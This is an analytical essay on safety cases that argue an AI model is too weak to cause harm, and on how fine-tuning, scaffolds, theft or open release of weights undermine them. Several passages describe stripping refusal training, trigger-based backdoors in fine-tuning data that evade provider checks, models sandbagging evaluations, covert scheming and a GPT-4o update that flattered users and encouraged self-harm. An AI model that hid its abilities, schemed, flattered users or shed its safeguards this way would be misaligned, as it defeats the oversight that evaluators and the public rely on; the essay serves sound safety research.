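# Whether safety arguments from inability hold once a model's weights can be modified

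## Safety cases, inability arguments and weights that others can change

An inability argument is the claim that an AI model is safe to release because it could not do a certain kind of serious harm even without safeguards. Developers support this claim by testing the model on tasks that stand in for steps towards, say, building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network, and reporting that it fails. The argument is weaker when people outside the company can alter the model. Someone who has the model's weights can train it further, remove the training that makes it decline dangerous requests, and connect it to tools that the testers never tried. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change.

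### What people change when they change a model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and its weights are the internal numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides this work into stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

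Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on new data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, they score its outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use both methods to make a raw model useful, and they also use fine-tuning to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use the same methods at a small fraction of the original cost, so a group that could never afford pretraining can still build on its results. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which a stronger model had generated.

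People can also extend what a model can do without changing its weights, by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, planning steps or copies of itself. With a scaffold, a model that only produces text can browse the web, run code and work through a long task. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built on it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many safeguards belong to the system. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is typically separate software, so anyone who runs the weights directly can leave it out.

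### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers cannot safely find out whether a model could help build a biological weapon by letting someone try. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative. Testers start with an outcome they fear, work out a strategy by which a person or an AI system could cause it, and then design a proxy task, a safe and gradable exercise that anyone following the strategy should be able to do. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is a terrorist bioweapon, the strategy is to ask a chatbot for complete instructions, and the proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. In another, an AI system copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has real power, and the proxy task is only to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, without help.

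Success at a range of test tasks shows that a model has the ability, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the test did not bring it out. A better prompt can raise scores a good deal, and Clymer and colleagues also allow for more advanced systems that underperform on purpose. To address this, they propose fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from people who can do the task, then testing it again. Changed weights were therefore part of the inability argument from the start, and a developer who tests only the version it plans to release does less than their argument requires.

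### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

A test result needs a supporting argument before it can justify a release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had previously shown that a plant or vehicle was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that examination, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Critics of safety cases say they can create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede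 that there is little empirical evidence for how well they work, though most practitioners rate them as effective.

They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes evaluation reports and the judgement of outside experts. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, so it has to address changes to the weights. A developer has to specify whether it will release the weights or offer the model only through an API, an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines. It also has to list which later changes, such as fine-tuning, the case covers and which would require a new case.

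The model in the sketch sits behind an API. The developer allows for a year of improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and for further training measured against a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. If improvements exceed this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. This rule is workable for a hosted model because the developer can see how customers use it and can suspend access while preparing the new case. A developer that had published the weights could still write a new case, but would have no way to act if it could no longer show that the model was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which calls this line of work very influential, makes the related criticism that safety cases need to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life as well as at deployment.

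Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that can go into a safety case by imagining a robber and a diamond. Perhaps the robber is an infant and could not steal anything. That is inability. Perhaps the robber is in jail, which corresponds to control: the AI system might do harm if it were free to, but monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it. Or perhaps this robber does not steal, which corresponds to trustworthiness: the system could do harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend. (They add a fourth argument, deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.)

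These arguments differ in what they assume about the weights. Clymer and colleagues list secured weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness. Control needs them because a person with a copy can run the model with the monitors and filters switched off. Trustworthiness has a similar weakness, because good behaviour comes from training and whoever holds the weights can train the model again. The inability argument has no such prerequisite. It is that the model is too weak to be dangerous even after open release, with every restriction removed.

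That makes inability the natural argument for an open-weight release, but some of the measures that Clymer and colleagues suggest for keeping such an argument sound over time depend on secure weights. These include tracking a model's capabilities after deployment and withdrawing the model if scaffolds improve too much. A developer that publishes the weights has to do without these measures and rely on forecasting and a wide enough gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

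### Why developers started with inability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used an inability argument for the worked example on cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, because they considered it "the simplest and best understood argument" available to a developer. It is simple partly because the developer doesn't have to predict what the model would choose to do. A trustworthiness argument has to cover rare inputs and situations unlike any in the tests, and a control argument has to show that nobody can get past the safeguards. For an inability argument, the developer needs a convincing set of tasks and a model that fails them after a serious attempt to make it succeed. The tools for this already existed in 2024. Buhl and colleagues note that companies had built their safety policies around capability thresholds, and had arguably already made inability arguments, without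 calling them that, in the reports they published with new models.

An argument from inability can be very strong if the model is weak enough. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They add that developers can't easily rule out that later modifications, such as better scaffolds, will make a system dangerous, so they have to show that their model falls well short of dangerous abilities. They rate arguments from dangerous-capability evaluations as strong in practicality and in the confidence they can give, but weak in scalability, meaning how far an argument still works as systems grow more capable. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy would probably have some of the abilities being tested for. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect inability arguments to be enough only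 for early safety cases.

Developers of closed models, whose weights are kept private, are already shifting from inability arguments to control arguments. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Those companies could no longer rely on inability in that domain, so they turned to control. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do the same, because it cannot enforce those controls on people who download the weights. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. The inability argument is therefore getting harder to make for open models, which have the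 fewest alternatives to it.

### Three ways that outsiders come to change a model

The most direct way for others to gain the ability to change a model's weights is for the developer to publish them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls a developer gives up by doing so. The developer can ship input and output filters with the model, but users can trivially disable them. It cannot centrally verify users, monitor for misuse or enforce its usage policy. It also cannot withdraw the model. When outside testing found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

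A few weaker measures remain available after release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Developers can monitor publicly hosted derivatives or try to embed identifying signals in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, and only as long as further training doesn't remove it. It also points to staged release, which keeps the usual controls available until the full weights are published. For the GLM-5.3 model, vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, broader access and an API followed, and the full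 weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

Weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. They report that some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment, and that research indicates AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. After a theft, the developer could still filter, monitor and withdraw its own service, but it could do none of this to the stolen copy.

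Theft is worse than publication in one respect, which is that a company planning to publish can prepare, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. A company that expects to keep its model behind an API may have put most of its effort into safeguards that don't apply to stolen weights. Closed developers therefore also have a reason to care about inability. A control argument for a closed model assumes that the weights are secure, and a single successful intrusion would make that assumption false.

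Customers who pay to fine-tune a model can also change its behaviour without receiving the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes how the customer uploads example prompts with the desired outputs, starts a training job and evaluates the result. The altered model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider keeps its filters and monitoring and can shut the model off. It can also intervene earlier. Microsoft screens customers' training data, fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before anyone can deploy it.

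Each of those checks has a known gap. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an adversary whose training data looks innocuous and whose model appears benign under evaluation until it receives a trigger known only to the adversary. Casper and colleagues note that several research groups have demonstrated vulnerabilities of this general kind through commercial fine-tuning services. Still, a provider that discovers the abuse can end it, so the safety case does not have to rely on inability alone. How much it must rely on inability depends on how good the checks are and on whether the provider tested what the model could do after the sort of training it sells.

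Tse and colleagues say that before an open release, a developer must reason about a distribution of possible downstream variants rather than a single deployed system. Scaffolds add to the variety, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) predicts that developers will find it increasingly hard to anticipate every modification. But the developer has tested only one version of the model, or at best that version and a few that its own staff altered. The safety claim covers every version that anyone else can make from the same weights, so it depends on what the tested versions' failure to do something dangerous can establish about the untested ones.

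## The premises between a failed test and a claim of safety

Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber template to make developers spell out reasoning they had mostly left implicit. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which the developer splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence bears directly on each. If a split depends on an assumption, the developer writes that assumption down as a separate claim. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim could fail despite its evidence.

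### From the objective to the result

The objective is to show that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't set a number for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold. They separate conventional attacks, which use techniques security specialists already understand, from novel ones that only AI would make possible. Nobody can design a test for an attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

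For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The template details one in which a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as dangerous if it raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer tests only the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system too weak to help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

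The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so a computer can grade the attempt. The developer sets the threshold by measuring how well people at each skill level do on the same exercises. It must also give evidence, from experiments or experts, that the exercises resemble the real work.

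The next step is the evaluation setup, in which the model can work alone, work with a person who gives it hints, or help volunteers attempt the tasks. The argument rests on a narrow result, that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline in this setup. The developer must then show that the low score doesn't come from weak elicitation or from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). In the most demanding version of the template, testers keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks until more effort brings little further gain.

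### Seven premises

To get from that narrow result back up to the objective, the developer needs seven premises.

1. The risk models are complete, so no serious route to harm is missing.
2. Failing the proxy task implies failing the real task.
3. The threshold is right, so a model that scores below it would not give dangerous help.
4. Elicitation was adequate, so the testers got as much out of each version as an attacker would.
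5. The versions tested cover those that other people will make.
6. The claim stays true as tools, data and attackers' skills improve.
7. If the claim turns out to be false, the developer can revise it and act in time.

Goemans and colleagues state the first four as claims that need evidence. They deal with the fifth mainly by defining their claim to cover any "realistic setting", which includes practical and typical fine-tuning and scaffolding. The last two appear in their treatment of novel attacks, but the developer needs them for conventional attacks too, because a better scaffold built after release can make the model capable of an attack that specialists already understand.

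*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for a different risk, that an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. It adds that if no test covers some relevant ability, the developer needs good reason to think that failure on the existing tests predicts failure on a test of that ability.

### What release does to each premise

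An incomplete list of risk models is a more serious problem when a developer releases the weights. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that testers must be able to find every route to harm that malicious users could find. They think this may be possible for misuse, though difficult where the attacker is a state. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments also keep some methods of attack secret. They say that a safety case for an open system may require more foresight, because a developer can't withdraw published weights when it learns of a route it missed. Testing only the easiest attacks is also less reliable after release, because it depends on models gaining abilities in order of difficulty. Someone could fine-tune the weights on one narrow speciality and produce a version that can carry out a hard attack but still fails at easier, unrelated ones.

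The same kind of specialisation could also break the link between the proxy and the real task. Barnett and Thiergart state that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, since otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still do the dangerous task another way. Goemans and colleagues ask only that performance on the two be correlated. That is reasonable for a model nobody alters, but a correlation observed in ordinary models may not hold for one trained for a single purpose.

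The human baselines remain valid after a model's weights are published, because publication doesn't change how well a novice or an apprentice does on the exercises. But it does remove safeguards that could keep a capability from causing harm. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because more kinds of people can modify it and nobody controls where it runs. The lower threshold has to account for both the points that modification could add to the score and the missing safeguards. A developer that doesn't separate these two adjustments could easily count one twice or leave one out.

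The premise about elicitation loses much of its support if the weights are public or leak. Before release, testers have an advantage over outsiders because they can fine-tune the model and work with a version that doesn't refuse. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can rule out misuse only if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They write that attackers with access to the weights are on "essentially the same footing" as testers. Some attackers may be ahead. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could train the model on a private database of software vulnerabilities that no tester has.

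*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two sample wordings for how a safety claim can deal with modified versions of a system. Under the first, nobody will modify the system so that it can use its capabilities to cause serious harm. Under the second, the system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Once the weights are public, the developer can't promise the first and has to defend the second, which is stronger. The sample argument then uses refusal training to support the second wording, which is a mistake because a modification can remove refusals.

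For an open-weight model, the claim of safety also has to hold for as long as the model is worth misusing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer justify how long its safety case remains valid and say what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An open-weight developer can do both, but nobody has to stop using their copy of the model when the safety case expires.

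Releasing the weights weakens the last premise the most. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that monitoring may not catch harms from the downstream use of open models in time, and they leave the remedy to whoever writes a full safety case. Even if monitoring did catch the harms in time, the developer could not recall the model and could do little more than warn defenders. The problem is milder for hosted models, which can be withdrawn, though a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product.

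### How doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they treat each claim as simply true or false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, assign probabilities to one small part of the template, the claim that the developer could detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. This part has seven components, and a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the whole, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them.

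The list of premises above also has seven items, so the same arithmetic applies. A developer that is 90% confident in each premise has 48% confidence in the whole chain if the premises are independent. If they are not, the figure could be as low as 30%. These percentages describe the argument and not the chance of harm, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness fails. But an argument may be unconvincing even when each of its steps is fairly convincing. For published weights, confidence in the seven-day fragment is close to zero however good the monitoring is, because nobody can take the model offline.

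### The claim as a maximum

The premises about risk models, proxies and the threshold determine what a test score means. If they hold, the remaining premise is a claim about the best score anyone could reach.

Let a "version" be a set of weights together with the prompts and scaffold around it, and let $s(v)$ be the score that version $v$ would get on average on the proxy task. Let $V(B,T)$ be all the versions that someone with budget $B$ could make from the released weights by date $T$, and let $\tau$ be the score judged dangerous. The inability claim is then

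$$\max_{v \in V(B,T)} s(v) < \tau$$

Testers make a few of these versions, $v_1$ to $v_k$, and score them. The best of a few can't be better than the best of all, so

$$\max_{i} s(v_i) \le \max_{v \in V(B,T)} s(v)$$

A test therefore gives a lower bound on the quantity that matters. The claim is false if any tested version reaches the threshold, but it may also be false if none does. To conclude that it is true, the developer also needs to know $g$, the most that anyone could add to the testers' best score. The claim follows if that score plus $g$ is below $\tau$. The test doesn't measure $g$, so the developer has to justify a value for $g$ in some other way.

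The formula includes a budget and a date because a model's absolute ceiling is "an increasingly elusive target", as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) put it in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They propose that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Which actors to consider and how much time to allow are separate questions. Increasing the budget or the period can only add versions to $V(B,T)$, so the maximum can rise but never fall.

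An attacker can also use other people's work. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. People with almost no budget could then obtain that version. A developer that sets $B$ at what a novice could achieve alone would miss this possibility.

Simulated tampering strictly gives a higher lower bound on what a model can do, although Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds". Testing a fine-tuned version brings the measured score closer to the maximum, which makes it much better evidence than a test of the model as released. But the score is an upper bound only if the testers did at least as well as every attacker in question would. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for fine-tuning tests if the weights will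 be released and treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### A worked example with three scores

A hypothetical model scores 20 out of 100 as released, on a test where the danger threshold is 50. It scores 35 when testers remove its refusals and 45 after they fine-tune it on the kind of work being tested.

The score of 20 measures how the released version behaves under the testers' prompts. This is relevant evidence for a hosted model that customers can't alter, and a 30-point safety margin looks comfortable. But if the weights are published, people can modify the model, and the result shows only that the highest score they could get from it is at least 20.

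When the score rose from 20 to 35, the testers learned that refusals had been hiding 15 points of ability the model already had. Its maximum score is at least 35, so a safety case that quoted 20 as the measure of inability would have been wrong.

The score of 45 supports only the claim that the versions this team made fall short of 50. To claim safety, the developer also has to show that nobody could add another five points within the stated budget and by the stated date. The scores give little reason to believe this, because the last step added ten points, and a new technique half as effective would bring the model to the threshold. The case would be stronger if the team had tried several more methods and each had added only a fraction of a point.

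The test score is also subject to measurement error. Suppose the test consists of 100 pass-or-fail tasks drawn at random from the wider class of tasks the developer cares about. A score of 45 then has a 95% confidence interval of about 35 to 55, which includes the threshold of 50. The developer could not be confident that even its own fine-tuned version was below the threshold.

### A worked example with no successes

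Suppose a model attempts one dangerous proxy task 100 times and never succeeds. It may still be able to do the task. If its true success rate on each attempt is $p$, the chance of 100 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3%, and the test can't exclude any rate below that.

A success rate of 3% sounds low, but a person with the weights can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

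$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The two 95% figures match because they come from the same equation. A record of 100 failures alone can't rule out a model that would usually succeed at least once in another 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that another 100 attempts would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing any success, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

This calculation gives the worst rate consistent with the test, though the true rate may be zero. The calculation also depends on two assumptions, both of which can fail in practice.

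The attempts have to be independent. If the model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail the same way every time, so retrying won't help. Averages across different tasks can mislead for the same reason. A model that always solves three tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 97 has an average success rate of 3%, but retrying won't raise that rate.

The person also has to recognise success. This is easy in a capture-the-flag exercise, where obtaining the string shows that the attempt worked. A set of 100 laboratory protocols, one of which works, is much less useful to someone who would have to try each at the bench to find it. Retrying may also be risky, since failed attempts on a live network can alert its defenders.

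Developers can measure the effect of repeated attempts by reporting pass-at-k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends reporting pass-at-k, or the success rate for a given budget, alongside any best-case result.

### Whether lower bounds can ever show safety

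In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything it can do. More thorough testing of the same kind, they argue, won't fix this. Their main example is the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. When another team ran the same model with a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

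*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that established methods can't give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how to judge an open release if evaluations are better at flagging risks than at providing assurance.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a finite number of failures can't prove that no version would succeed. But this is true of most claims about what something cannot do, and people still have good grounds for some of them. The CyberSecEval result also supports a more limited conclusion than they draw. It shows that one benchmark run missed most of what the model could do with better tools, but not that a determined attempt at elicitation would have missed as much.

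A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers were more likely to find that ability if it existed. Suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. If the testers would have missed a real ability half the time, a failed test raises the probability of inability from 50% to 67%. If they would have missed it only one time in 20, the probability rises to 95%. Continuing elicitation until returns diminish is worth the effort because it lowers the chance of missing a real ability.

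Testing models on easier tasks also helps. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes a direct inability argument, in which the model fails at the dangerous action, from an indirect one, in which it lacks a skill that the action requires. Balesni and colleagues also suggest mapping how capabilities depend on each other, and breaking a task into smaller steps when models score zero on the whole task.

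Testing the steps of a task separately can easily distinguish models that a test of the whole task often can't. Suppose a task has five necessary steps, and success at each is independent of the others. A model that manages each step 40% of the time would complete the whole task about 1% of the time, while one that manages each step 10% of the time would complete it once in 100,000 attempts. In 100 trials of the whole task, the stronger model has a better than one in three chance of scoring zero, and the weaker one almost certainly will. If the weaker model's scores on the individual steps barely move after weeks of fine-tuning and new scaffolds, that is evidence that the remaining gap is small compared with the distance to the threshold.

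A model's failure at a step protects against misuse only if the attacker can't do that step without the model, because someone with a little expertise may fill in whatever the model gets wrong. Even when known methods for improving the model bring diminishing returns, a new method can start the gains again. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which only just fails every component might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. An inability argument of this kind therefore needs the model to fail by a wide margin on steps plainly easier than the real task.

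An argument from inability also needs a reason to think that a weak model can't be made arbitrarily capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss the view that the underlying model still limits what scaffolds and extra computing can achieve, and accept that many of the best-known gains came from models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach dangerous outcomes as widely available models improve, even if the upper limit on capability doesn't change.

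The external review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues gives an idea of how much assurance careful tests now provide. They examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant skills on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked those skills in deployment. These ratings are judgements, and the two reviewers who made them found the exercise more useful than its outputs. The case also concerned a closed model used inside the company, which is an easier setting than an open release where strangers can alter the weights.

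### When a proxy overstates ability

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons. A developer can train for anything a tester can specify precisely enough to grade automatically, so a model may do well on the test without acquiring the broader ability. Test questions leak into training data. Real tasks are messier than the test tasks that stand in for them. Incidental obstacles can have the opposite effect and make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a capable agent may fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA that a human user could solve in seconds. These errors don't reliably cancel, so a developer can't assume that leaked questions have made up for weak elicitation.

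An inability argument requires that failing the proxy implies failing the real task, but it doesn't depend on what passing implies. A proxy that is too easy therefore does no harm while the model keeps failing it. If the model passes, the developer loses its evidence of safety without gaining good evidence of danger, and may hold back a harmless model.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how far a convenient score can overstate harm. They used 225 automatically generated attacks to try to get past the refusals of each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and had another language model judge the answers. The judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but when one of the researchers read those answers, none contained harmful content that anyone could act on. The same check lowered GPT-4o's figure from 60.9% to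 45.8%. Only one person did the manual check, and two automated graders using a published rubric rated 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's answers as harmful, which is still far below 40%.

In their other experiment, a small model with 1.2 billion parameters, working inside a purpose-built pipeline, found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a piece of software. Without the pipeline's handcrafted parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. Crediting the weights with all nine would greatly overestimate what the model contributes. The pipeline's score still counts towards the maximum, since other people could build something similar. But withholding the weights would do little to stop them if the result depended mostly on the handcrafted parts and another small model could replace this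 one.

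## Refusal, concealment and inability as reasons a model fails a test

A model may score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities because it declined the task, because it has an ability that the test didn't bring out, or because it lacks the ability. The score can be the same in each case, but only a lack of ability supports an inability argument. People with the weights can train refusals away, and a latent capability, which the model has but doesn't show, may appear once somebody finds the right prompt or does a little fine-tuning.

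The line between latent ability and inability depends partly on what people can do to the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose that a model has an ability if some prompt can bring it out without itself supplying the ability. The prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, for example, but may not include a French–English dictionary. They note that this definition leaves out abilities that people with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. For an open-weight model those abilities have to count too, so the definition must take into account how much training is needed.

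### How to tell the three apart

Testers can check for refusal by reading the answers and by running a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If that version still fails, they can fine-tune it on a few correct solutions and test it on different problems. A large gain suggests the model already had the ability, provided those solutions could not have taught it.

Suppose a test has 200 questions about virology, and a model's score rises from 25% to 70% after training on five worked answers that share no facts with the test. Five answers can't contain that much virology, so the knowledge must already have been in the model's weights. If the training set had 5,000 answers, the same gain would be ambiguous. A useful control is to give the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If its score rises just as much, the training probably taught the skill or just the format of the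 answers.

| Reason for the low score | Without refusals | After a few correct examples | After extensive training | Does it support an inability argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Score rises | Stays high | Stays high | No |
| Latent ability | Little change | Score rises sharply | Stays high | No |
| Missing ability | Little change | Little change | Score may rise slowly | Yes, against people who can't do that much training |

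Real results are often mixed, because a model can refuse some tasks, deliberately underperform on others and be unable to do the rest. The table is also reliable only if each intervention works and does no damage, so testers need to check both.

### How much refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the capabilities that refusals hide in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, each as released and again after removing its safeguards.

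The researchers measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves. They counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, even when the model was about to refuse. To test compliance, they generated 1,111 openly harmful requests and used an automated grader to judge whether the model had complied. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this estimate between the model with its safeguards intact and the model with them removed.

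The table shows their biology results for one removal technique that they applied at every size.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Compliance, intact | Compliance, stripped | Accuracy × compliance, intact | Accuracy × compliance, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
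| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Stripping the safeguards changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in nine of the ten models. Refusal training had changed what the models would say without removing their knowledge. In the Llama family, the gap roughly doubles from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. It dips at 70B because that model already complied with 18% of the requests.

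The Qwen gap also grows, but partly because the larger models refused more. The smallest hardly refused at all, so the technique had little to remove. A widening gap can therefore reflect stronger refusals as well as greater knowledge. An inability argument should rest on the stripped model's score instead, because a model that never refuses has no safety gap and could still be very dangerous.

Even the scores measured after stripping refusals are lower bounds. A different technique, which needed no training, brought biology compliance to at least 98% in every model of 7 billion parameters or more on which it worked. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. After Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models of 3 billion parameters and above on data with only safe responses, the models complied with 60% to 86% of the harmful biology requests.

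Some removal techniques damage the model in ways that testers could mistake for inability. On harmless trivia questions, the 8B Llama model's quality score fell from 93% to 70% after the fine-tuning shown in the table, but only to 92% after the technique that needed no training. A team that tried only the fine-tuning could have underestimated the model.

The combined score is a rough proxy. Guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that had no relevant knowledge but complied with every request would score 0.25, not far below the smallest stripped Llama's score. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones in WMDP. The comparison between intact and stripped versions is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

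Researchers already knew that fine-tuning removes refusals. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that it efficiently undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite their work among several studies that needed very little data to do this. The toolkit provided a new measurement of how much knowledge lay behind the refusals across a wide range of model sizes.

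### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Developers of open-weight models have typically tested only the version they planned to release. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents in 2025 and found that Alibaba had reported low compliance for Qwen-2.5 but, as far as they could tell, had not tried to remove its safeguards. Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but published neither methods nor results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. Earlier that year, the same four researchers had argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results from before and after safeguards are added.

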